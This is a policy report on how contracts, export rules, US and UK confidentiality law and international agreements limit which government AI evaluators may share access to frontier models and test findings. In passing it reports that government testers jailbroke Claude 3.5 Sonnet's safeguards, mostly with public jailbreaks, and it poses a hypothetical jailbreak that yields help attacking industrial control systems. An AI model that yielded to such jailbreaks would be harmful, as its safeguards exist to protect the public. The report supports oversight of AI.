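# Export controls and testing agreements that limit the sharing of frontier AI model access with foreign and international evaluators

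## What a developer shares with a government tester, and who else might want it

Several governments run institutes that test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, for abilities such as hacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A few companies, most of them American, build these models. The institutes test what the companies give them, often before public release.

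Suppose one of these institutes has tested an unreleased model and found something worrying. An institute in a friendly country and an international body both ask to see the model or, failing that, the findings. What the first institute may pass on depends on exactly what they request, because "the model" and "the findings" each cover several things, and a contract or an export rule may block one of them but not another.

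### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A trained model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it, retrain it or remove its refusals, and the developer would not see this or be able to undo it. With hosted access, the file stays on the developer's servers, and the tester sends prompts and reads the replies. The developer can log the prompts, limit their number and close the account.

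Hosted access can include much more than chatting with the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testing into three levels of access. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next pieces of text, or the option to retrain the model on the tester's own data. White-box access also shows the network's internal activity, which the developer can provide through an interface without handing over the weights.

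Deeper access can leak information about the model itself, though. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester can work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and that white-box access could in the extreme case help someone reconstruct the weights. A developer that gives a national institute this access therefore has reason to care who else can use it, even if the developer never transfers any files.

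Testers also ask for versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. If it won't help with an attack on a power grid, a tester cannot tell whether it has the skill to do so. This matters because safeguards fail. In 2024 the US and UK institutes both tried jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its refusals, on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the US developer Anthropic. Both got through, the US institute in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. A test run with the safeguards on can therefore understate what a determined user will later get out of the model.

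Developers do give government testers models without safeguards. Anthropic gave the two institutes models "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards", along with internal documents on how the safeguards work and live scores from its filters, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says developers "frequently" give the American institute such unprotected models. Charnock and colleagues point out that a dishonest tester could use a model without refusals to help carry out a cyberattack. Developers would least want this version passed on to a second institute, even though that institute would learn the most from it.

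### Five test cases

Most of what a foreign or international evaluator might ask for falls into five kinds of transfer, listed roughly from most to least sensitive.

1. The weights. This means a copy of the file itself. Anthropic's account of its work with the two institutes mentions no such transfer. NIST did announce that the American agreements support testing in classified environments, without specifying how a model gets into one.

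2. Hosted access to the released model. Any customer can have this, so passing it on looks trivial. It isn't always. In June 2026 the US government put temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that cut off foreign users, and Fable 5 was a model on general sale.

3. Hosted access to an unreleased or safeguard-reduced version. Some models sit on the border with ordinary released ones. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, but only for approved partners and with relaxed safeguards, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes. A foreign institute cannot simply sign up for it, so it belongs here and not with the models that anyone can buy.

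4. Test materials. These are the prompts an institute used, the transcripts of what the model replied, and any attacks that worked.

5. Written results. They range from a full technical report to a single sentence. An example near the short end comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT: it once gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a bare assurance that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results.

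Test materials are awkward to share because they have more than one owner. The institute wrote the prompts, and the company's model produced the replies. A working attack is the institute's invention, but it also describes a weakness in the company's defenses. Releasing any of this material may therefore require agreement from both the institute and the company.

Institutes also have their own reasons to withhold some test material. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian institute on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists test questions with dangerous content, attack methods that would help malicious users, and questions that lose their value once they leak into the training data of later models. The post suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted governments and the developer, and would allow institutes to share documented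 jailbreak methods securely with the developer or with other governments' institutes.

Both detail and timing matter when sharing written results. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) assessed each kind of information by whether it includes a company's proprietary information and whether a leak would speed up rivals or endanger national security. She classed standards and testing software as safe to share by default with other institutes. She put pre-release test results in a gray area if the institute shares them after the model's release, but in her most sensitive group, along with weights and pre-release access, if it shares them before. For now, she would not share information in that group with a wide network of institutes, though she leaves room for sharing it with particular allies.

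She calls this advice provisional, and it covers what would be prudent, not what the law or a contract allows. But it explains why a two-page summary can be as sensitive as a login if it arrives a week before launch, which a simple ranking of the five would miss.

### The bodies that test, and the ones that might ask

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models by agreement with their developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. The White House finalized a wider framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but that too is voluntary and was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI has also stopped publishing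 its research, and its staff now report to the White House, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. A foreign institute that could once read some of CAISI's findings online would now have to ask for them.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), dates from 2023. It also cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). For example, AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although comparable American organizations did, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the "lack of statutory powers for model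 access" among the gaps in British law. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

Two European Union bodies matter here. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and is the only body in this group with a legal power to demand access to a model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, based in Greece, got access to Mythos 5 by negotiation in September 2026, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. An EU spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models,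 including GPT-6 Astra.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Britain coordinates it. Its work so far is about evaluation methods. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just finished a first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its account of the meeting, mentions no sharing of access to models. Anything the network learned about an unreleased model would have to come from a member or the developer.

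Britain and Australia have also agreed, in a memorandum, to share information on emerging AI capabilities and risks and on how best to test for them, according to Mathers in *Australia and UK governments ink agreement on AI safety and security*. The agreement leads Australia to expect such information, but it gives AISI no new right over a company's secrets.

### Onward sharing and parallel access

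A second evaluator can get at a model or its test results by two routes, and two versions of one Anthropic model illustrate them.

Before the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, the British institute tested a near-final version and gave its results to the American institute. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes a statement saying so. This is onward sharing, in which one institute passes what it learned from a developer's model to another. As far as the statement goes, the American institute received only written results and did not have access to the model.

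Both institutes had access to the upgraded version before its release that October. They ran separate tests and published their findings together. With this parallel access, neither institute needed to share its login with the other, and each could use its own methods. To test hacking, the US institute gave the model 40 public challenges, of which it solved 32.5%. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and reported a 36% success rate on the apprentice-level tasks. The two figures are not comparable, and that is a fair argument for having both sets of results.

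Parallel access is usually better for the second evaluator, which can ask its own questions and doesn't depend on what the first institute had permission to share. It does require the developer to agree a second time. Onward sharing takes less effort from the developer, but the second evaluator gets only what the first one collected.

Sharing a login is also difficult in practice because outside testers often have very little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once an institute's account closes, it has no access to pass on, whatever its agreement permits. It still has its transcripts and its report, so late requests will mostly be about those.

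### Contract, export law, request

Three kinds of restriction can stop a transfer. One is contractual, since the agreement that gives an institute access to a developer's model can limit who else may use that access or learn the developer's proprietary information.

Export law can also restrict sharing, even when the developer is willing. A government may require a license before certain technology goes to a foreign person or country, and the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models were an order of this type. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the restrictions cut off ENISA, while some early users of a preview version, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their access.

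A government can also ask developers not to share their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). By mid-October it had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

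Classification is a fourth, separate barrier. When a government classifies a test result, only people with the right clearance and a need to know can see it, and neither the developer's consent nor an export license changes that. Classification mainly affects test materials and written results, since the government produces those itself. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which barrier applies. In the joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the biology section relies on American tests alone because the British institute, without giving a reason, was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

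## What testing agreements say about passing on access and information

CAISI tests models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No full text of these agreements appears to be public. NIST quotes no clauses in its announcements, and no copy seems to have been released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request government records. The public evidence of what CAISI may pass on is limited to press releases, the contracts that NIST does publish, and the laws that bind all federal employees.

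### The American agreements

The two oldest agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute and signed separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum gave the institute a way to access major new models before and after their public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to give both companies safety feedback "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute".

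That phrase is the closest NIST's announcements come to stating a term about a foreign evaluator. It suggests that both companies expected the Americans to discuss their models with the British. It does not show whether the memoranda allowed this in general, whether the companies agreed to it case by case, or whether the British relied on their own access.

CAISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed the terms. In May 2026 NIST announced that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said that the work with the two companies was "ongoing" and reflected "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither statement described the changes, so the 2024 text, even if it leaked, would not be enough to establish what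 CAISI may do now.

NIST announced the renegotiation alongside the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements therefore seem to allow a good deal of sharing inside the US government. NIST did not mention sharing outside the government or, this time, the British institute.

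That omission probably means little, because the two institutes were still testing together well after the change of administration. In September, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in evaluations it completed with AISI.

The only known terms cover early access, testing after release, joint research, a role for other agencies, and support for classified work. Everything about confidentiality is inference. The agreements almost certainly restrict what CAISI can disclose, because developers give it models without safeguards and would be unlikely to do so otherwise. They may well contain a consent rule like the one in NIST's standard contracts, but that is less certain. No public information shows whether they list AISI or any other foreign institute as a permitted or excluded recipient.

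Agreements between two US agencies are easier to find. For example, the Energy Department's website has its 2024 memorandum with the Commerce Department on AI testing (Department of Energy, 2024).

### A framework that only participants can read

The White House's voluntary testing framework from August 2026 has its own terms for early government access, which are also secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order the president signed in June, called for the framework. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This access would be subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

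The finished framework is supposed to spell out those requirements, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so it might directly address onward sharing. But the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, leaving US allies uncertain about them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It is also unclear how the framework fits with CAISI's own agreements.

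Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under FOIA in August and sued on September 1. The first batch of records was 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full. One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

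Most of the other withheld records were messages to AI companies identifying which trusted partners could have a model early. The government is withholding these partly on grounds of business confidentiality, saying the names come from the companies' confidential customer lists. If that argument holds, a foreign institute could not use FOIA even to find out who else has the model. The lawsuit does not cover CAISI's agreements, but a request for those would probably meet some of the same objections.

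### The terms NIST normally uses

The public contract most similar to the CAISI agreements is the one that members of NIST's AI consortium sign. The consortium is a group of companies, universities and other organizations that works with NIST on how to measure AI systems. Its contract, which dates from December 2023, is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party.

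This contract shows NIST's usual terms, not what CAISI agreed with Anthropic or anyone else. The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding, which may have a different legal basis. CAISI does use CRADAs for some of its work, though. ExecutiveGov reported that it signed one with OpenMined, whose software lets researchers analyze data without seeing or copying it.

Under Article 4.1, the central rule, NIST may not disclose a member's proprietary information outside the federal government without written consent. The article would not stop NIST from showing a company's documents to the National Security Agency, but NIST would need consent to show them to AISI, however close the two institutes are, or to an international agency.

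A foreign government can join the consortium, but under Article 2.2 it does so through an international agreement. A foreign institute's government therefore has to settle terms with the United States before the institute can join, whereas a university just signs a form.

What can be passed on depends largely on what counts as proprietary. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026), a template contract from an Energy Department laboratory, sets three conditions for proprietary information. It must have been developed with private money outside the agreement, be marked as proprietary, and contain trade secrets or business information that FOIA treats as confidential. A frontier model's weights would easily meet the first and last conditions. A company's internal description of its safeguards probably would too, but it would fall outside this definition if nobody had marked the document.

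An older NIST template, from 2014, has a separate category called "CRADA Data" for all recorded information first produced in the joint work, except proprietary information. This would include a test score that the institute measured but not a company's account of how it trained the model, even if both appeared in the same report.

Articles 4.4 and 4.5 of the consortium contract cover results and include a 30-day review. Such a review usually lets a partner check a draft for its own confidential information before publication. This slows the institute down, but it is weaker than a right to refuse publication, because a company that dislikes a score has to show that the score reveals something confidential.

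For frontier models, though, the most important clause may be Article 4.6, which requires a separate agreement for sensitive model tests. The consortium's fairly open terms for results were therefore not meant to cover the tests a foreign institute would most want to hear about. CAISI's memoranda with the developers may be such agreements, and they could be much stricter.

Article 7.6 of the consortium contract covers export control, which no contract can waive. The Department of Energy requires its laboratories to review their CRADA work for export control, because that work can produce information and technology that export rules cover. This report discusses what counts as an export later, in "When giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export".

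When an agreement ends, the general CRADA template from NIST (2018) also requires NIST to return or destroy any material the partner provided, unless both sides agree otherwise in writing. If a foreign institute asks for information a year later, NIST may have kept its own results but not the documents needed to interpret them.

The 2023 wording may already be out of date. NIST relaunched the consortium under a new name in 2026 and required existing members to sign an amendment to stay in, according to NIST. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that the rules for classified and national security work were to come after the launch.

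### A more open contract for less sensitive tests

NIST has also published a contract that permits far more sharing, for its research program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In ARIA, members of the public and trained testers talk to chatbots that companies submit. The chatbots handle three low-stakes tasks, including planning meals and discussing television shows without spoilers. The company keeps the model on its own servers and gives NIST login credentials and some software for connecting to it.

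Under NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement* for the program, the credentials and software that NIST receives are proprietary. NIST may not redistribute them except as the agreement allows, and it must delete them within 60 days of the project's end, though it may keep one copy to prove compliance. The chatbot's replies are "Non-Proprietary Data". NIST may publish them, along with the users' prompts, the assessors' scores and its own analysis, once it has removed personal information.

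The company agrees at the start that it does not own the findings. It can withdraw with 30 days' notice, but NIST keeps the right to use the replies it has already collected. If the company has recorded the conversations, it may publish its chatbot's side of them but not the rest.

Under these terms, a foreign institute could, without special permission, read whatever NIST chose to publish, but NIST could not pass the login on to it without the company's agreement.

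ARIA is weak evidence about what a frontier developer would accept, because leaked test conversations about topics like dinner would do little harm, and because the agreement rules out using the tests for oversight or certification. Testing agreements usually extend the company's confidentiality to whatever its model wrote, but ARIA shows that they don't have to. NIST's lawyers drafted the opposite arrangement in a clause of only a few lines.

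### The laws behind the clauses

Several federal laws would limit CAISI even if its agreements contained no confidentiality clause at all.

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A developer's notes on its filters, given to CAISI under a nondisclosure clause, would fit that description well.

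The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The exemption would let CAISI refuse a foreign institute's request, but it would not stop CAISI from volunteering the same material.

The Trade Secrets Act is a criminal law that applies to federal employees personally. An employee who discloses trade secrets, or certain other business information learned on the job, can face up to a year in prison and loses the job, unless another law authorizes the disclosure. The Act has no general exception for friendly governments. It covers what an employee learns from a government examination as well as what a company hands over, so a test finding that reveals how a model works inside could fall under it. For a CAISI scientist thinking of sharing such a finding with a colleague in London, the Act is probably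 a bigger worry than a breach of contract.

Disclosure is a crime only if it is unauthorized, so Congress could pass a law that lets CAISI share certain findings with named allies. The company's consent normally makes disclosure lawful too, which is one reason NIST's contracts ask for it in writing.

The federal law on CRADAs, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), bars a federal laboratory from disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information that it obtained from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them. NETL's model contract applies this provision by letting either party mark qualifying results as "Protected CRADA Information".

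Under a CRADA, even the government's own findings can become confidential. Suppose a test shows roughly how large an unreleased model is, which the company never told the institute and would have kept secret. The company or the institute could mark the result as confidential, and a foreign institute would then have no more claim to it than to the company's internal files.

This last law applies only to CRADAs, so its five-year protection for results is not available if CAISI's memoranda rest on another legal authority, as the ARIA agreement does. The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 would still apply.

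### What the British agreements leave out

The British government has published the full text of the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which its technology department, DSIT, signed in December 2025. The memorandum runs for 36 months and covers schools, scientific research and public services as well as AI security. Google DeepMind promises to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, conduct joint research with it, and exchange more technical information about what the models can do.

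The memorandum has no clause on whether AISI may share its access or findings with third parties such as CAISI or the EU AI Office. It also has no general confidentiality clause, and its only rules on handling data concern privacy law and personal data. It does not define "priority", so it is unclear whether AISI should get a model before other governments, before the public, or just before ordinary researchers.

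The memorandum is also "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements". The last clause allows for a separate, binding nondisclosure agreement between AISI and Google DeepMind. Such an agreement probably exists, since AISI works with unreleased models, and if so, it would contain the rules on onward sharing.

Even without such an agreement, AISI would probably not be free to share. English law protects confidential information without a contract if the person who received it knew or should have known that it was confidential. Someone who receives a login to an unreleased model clearly knows that it is confidential. The memorandum's weak legal status mainly hurts AISI, which can't insist on access, and does little to reduce its duty of confidentiality.

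Britain also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2025, are broad memoranda on AI cooperation, like the one with Google DeepMind, and are unlikely to contain detailed rules on who may see a test result. AISI failed to get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before launch, which shows that a cooperative relationship does little to guarantee access if a company or its home government decides to withhold it.

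### An example: warning a foreign institute about a flaw

Suppose the American institute tests an unreleased model and finds a jailbreak that reliably gets past its filters, after which the model gives working help with attacks on industrial control systems. The institute knows a foreign counterpart will test a similar model next week and wants to warn it. Suppose also that the consortium's CRADA governs the test and that definitions from the NETL and 2014 NIST templates fill its gaps.

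The institute can tell other US agencies right away because Article 4.1 restricts only disclosure outside the federal government. Before telling the foreign institute, it has to consider each part of the warning separately.

| Part of the warning | Whose information it is | What the contract requires |
|---|---|---|
| Login to the model | The company's | Written consent |
| Internal documents on how the filters work | The company's, if marked | Written consent |
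| The model's name and launch date | The company's, if marked and not yet public | Written consent |
| The prompts that got through | The institute's, unless they draw on the company's documents | 30-day review, and consent for any part that reveals company secrets |
| The model's replies | Unclear: the test produced them, but they may reveal company secrets | 30-day review, and consent where they do |
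| Success rate and a judgment of how serious the flaw is | The institute's | 30-day review |
| A general warning that identifies no company or model | The institute's | Probably nothing |

The prompts are the hardest case and the most useful part to the foreign institute. A jailbreak that the testers found by trial and error is their own work, but one that targets a gap they found in the company's description of its filters reveals part of that description. The more the company cooperates, the harder it is to say that the finding belongs to the testers' institute alone.

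If the review applies to private warnings as well as published papers, the institute has to wait up to 30 days before sending a warning. That is as long as the whole early-access period in the June executive order, so the model could be on sale before the warning goes out. A company can waive the wait, but one that doesn't want to help can delay the warning for the full 30 days without having to refuse.

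The general warning can be shared immediately, and it is somewhat useful because the foreign institute then knows to test models against attacks on industrial systems. But the institute can't reproduce the result or tell whether its own model has the same flaw, and it may not know which company to ask.

In practice the institute would probably phone the developer. The developer could then contact the foreign institute itself or agree to let the first institute send the details. This works well when the developer sees the warning as a chance to fix its product. The developer should also agree more readily if the foreign institute already has the same model under its own agreement, because there is little left to protect.

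This analysis covers only the contract. The flaw might also be classified, or sharing its details might need an export license. Because this is a sensitive test of a frontier model, Article 4.6 would also call for a separate agreement, which could replace any of the rules in the table.

### Why developers want a veto, and what is wrong with it

Developers have a good case for some of this control because each additional recipient is another possible source of leaks, which could be serious given what deep access and unprotected models can expose.

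Sending information abroad also puts it beyond the reach of the laws that protected it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, American federal employees can be imprisoned for disclosing trade secrets, but the Act does not apply to officials of a foreign institute. That institute has its own secrecy rules and freedom of information law, and a court in its country would decide how much protection they give. A developer can study one institute's rules before sharing a model with it, but can't easily do this for every other institute that the first might want to brief.

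Perhaps the strongest argument for limiting onward sharing is that it keeps companies candid with testers. Testing in the United States is voluntary, so a company that fears its information will be passed on can share less. It might still provide the model but hold back the internal documents and the unprotected version, which would make the tests worse for everyone. American courts have accepted this reasoning in other fields. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a case about safety reports on nuclear plants, a federal appeals court gave extra protection to information that companies submit voluntarily, partly so that they would keep submitting it.

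The objection to a consent rule is that it lets the company being tested decide who learns the result. Developers have the least reason to agree to share bad results, which are the ones other governments most need. If companies readily agree to share good results but stall over bad ones, a foreign institute that receives ten reassuring reports can't tell how many worrying ones it missed.

Secrecy about the terms makes this worse. In a September 2026 letter to the president, a coalition warned that a confidential process for early access to frontier models "raises serious questions about public accountability and transparency" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The coalition was concerned about the American public, but foreign institutes have a similar problem. When CAISI doesn't pass on access or information, they cannot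 tell whether the company refused, the agreement forbade it, or CAISI never asked.

The strength of the candor argument depends on whether companies could realistically refuse to take part. The executive order does not require them to, but a legal analysis published by Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks reputational harm and scrutiny on national security grounds. If so, the government could ask for wider sharing and still get the models. It has less leverage over the most sensitive extras, such as internal documents, because a company can take part without offering them.

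The objection is much stronger for results than for access. A company has a fair claim to decide who gets its weights, unprotected models and internal documents, but a weaker claim over a government's own finding that a model can help attack a power plant, as long as the finding doesn't reveal how the model works. The consortium contract roughly follows this distinction, requiring consent to share the company's information and a review to share results. The agreements that govern the most important tests may not, and foreign institutes can't check without the text.

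## How several institutes have tested the same model

Governments have signed several agreements to test AI together, and in late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of two models they had tested before release. But the public evidence mostly suggests that access given to one institute is not in practice available to its allies. When two institutes have tested the same unreleased model, each seems to have had its own arrangement with the developer. Only one published case clearly shows an institute passing results to another that lacked access. Allies may also exchange findings privately, so sharing could be more common than the published cases suggest.

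### What governments have promised each other

The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on AI testing on April 1, 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes would develop a common approach to evaluations, do research together and explore exchanging staff. They would also run at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model" and share information across all their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

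The word "contracts" matters most here. If AISI has promised a developer not to disclose something, the memorandum leaves that promise in force.

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a broader deal, in which the institutes agreed to "share model access". That phrase appears in neither the British summary nor the American press release. The press release, the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, promises only to share information about the capabilities and risks of models. AISI may have been referring to the joint test on a public model. If the memorandum does contain a broader promise, the limit on contracts would presumably apply to that too.

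A second US-UK agreement followed in September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* calls for CAISI and AISI to work on best practices for measurement and standards, better understand the most advanced models, and exchange staff. It does not mention sharing access or test results. It creates no binding obligations and does not change the two governments' existing agreements.

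The United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea that October, and neither is legally binding, according to McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025). The White House wrote in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) that the Japanese deal will "refocus" CAISI's partnership with Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Korean deal covers joint work on measurement and standards, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*.

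Britain's May 2026 memorandum with Australia comes closest to covering results. The UK government's press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, says the two institutes will share research findings as well as information on AI capabilities. But neither the press release nor the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) mentions model access or an exception to a developer's confidentiality terms. Neither says whether the memorandum is binding. The Australian institute was still being set up, so it would have had few tests of its own to share at first.

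Other agreements relate less directly to testing the same model. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* promises that the two countries will share testing expertise, staff and computing power, and its "priority access" means access to British computers. According to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*, the EU AI Office and Singapore's institute have an administrative arrangement on the development and responsible use of safe AI. Britain and Germany agreed in June 2026 to share best practice on evaluation. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the German minister added that the cooperation reflects the powers the AI Act gives to the EU AI Office.

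None of these agreements appears to promise access to a company's model, and none could override a developer's confidentiality terms, because the developer is not a party to them. Even a binding treaty might not override those terms. In Britain, a treaty changes domestic law only once Parliament legislates, so AISI would need an Act before it could ignore a duty of confidence. In the United States, a memorandum that disclaims legal force is unlikely to count as legal authorization under the Trade Secrets Act.

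The agreements still help institutes agree on how to test, and they give an institute that wants access to a model a good reason to ask the developer.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In their first published joint test, the American and British institutes evaluated the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This went further than the memorandum, which promised a test on a public model, because both institutes had access to the model before its release on October 22, 2024. They tested it separately but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

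The institutes got access to the model separately. The American institute had signed its memorandum with Anthropic in August. AISI had tested the previous version of Claude before that, so it must have had its own arrangement. The institutes planned further tests after release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies", which suggests that they relied on those agreements rather than the one between their governments.

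In December they published a second report, on OpenAI's o1, with the same design. The table shows how they divided the work on both models.

| Area | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions, with and without software tools | Findings not published |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving a machine-learning model | Private tasks in software engineering, general reasoning and acting as an agent |
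| Safeguards (Claude only) | Public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |

The US institute mostly used public tests, while the UK's AISI mostly used private ones. A practical advantage of parallel access is that AISI could contribute scores from its private tasks without sharing the tasks with anyone.

Both institutes gave the developer their findings before each release and published them four weeks after the release of Claude and 13 days after that of o1. They must have seen at least some of each other's results while writing the reports, but both already had the model by then.

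The o1 test also shows that information moved much more freely within the American government than between US AISI and UK AISI. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says that specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The technical report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), adds that experts from the two security agencies read transcripts of the model's attempts. There is no public sign that the two institutes read each other's transcripts.

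The early version of o1 lacked some of the safety measures planned for release. It also had trouble using software tools, which both institutes had to work around. Because of these problems, readers may need to know how a test was run to interpret its score.

Even the published scores are inconsistent. NIST's summary gives o1 a score of 36% on AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 46% for the best earlier model. The technical report gives 46% for both. An institute that had only the summary would think o1 was worse at these tasks than the best earlier model, and it would need the test logs or access to the model to check.

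In the one clear case of onward sharing, AISI passed on its results for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet around the time of that model's release in June 2024. The American institute had no agreement with Anthropic until August, and by October it could run its own tests. Onward sharing looks to have been a stopgap until both institutes had access, but it is hard to be sure from only one case.

It also passes on any weakness in the first institute's access. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* infers that AISI had only shallow access that June, because Anthropic said it had used internal techniques to get the model to answer without refusing. If that is right, both institutes had results that may have understated what the model could do.

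### Joint testing since then

By the end of October 2026, UK AISI's blog page, *Updates on AISI's work*, listed only one further joint evaluation with CAISI and no joint report on an unreleased model after o1. The list may be incomplete, since CAISI said in 2025 that it had worked with AISI on security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In 2026, AISI published its evaluations of two major American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, under its own name.

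The only joint evaluation was of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, a week before the institutes published their findings, and planned to release the weights by July 27. Neither institute needed the other's help to get access.

According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It never ran its own code on the target, which the strongest models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

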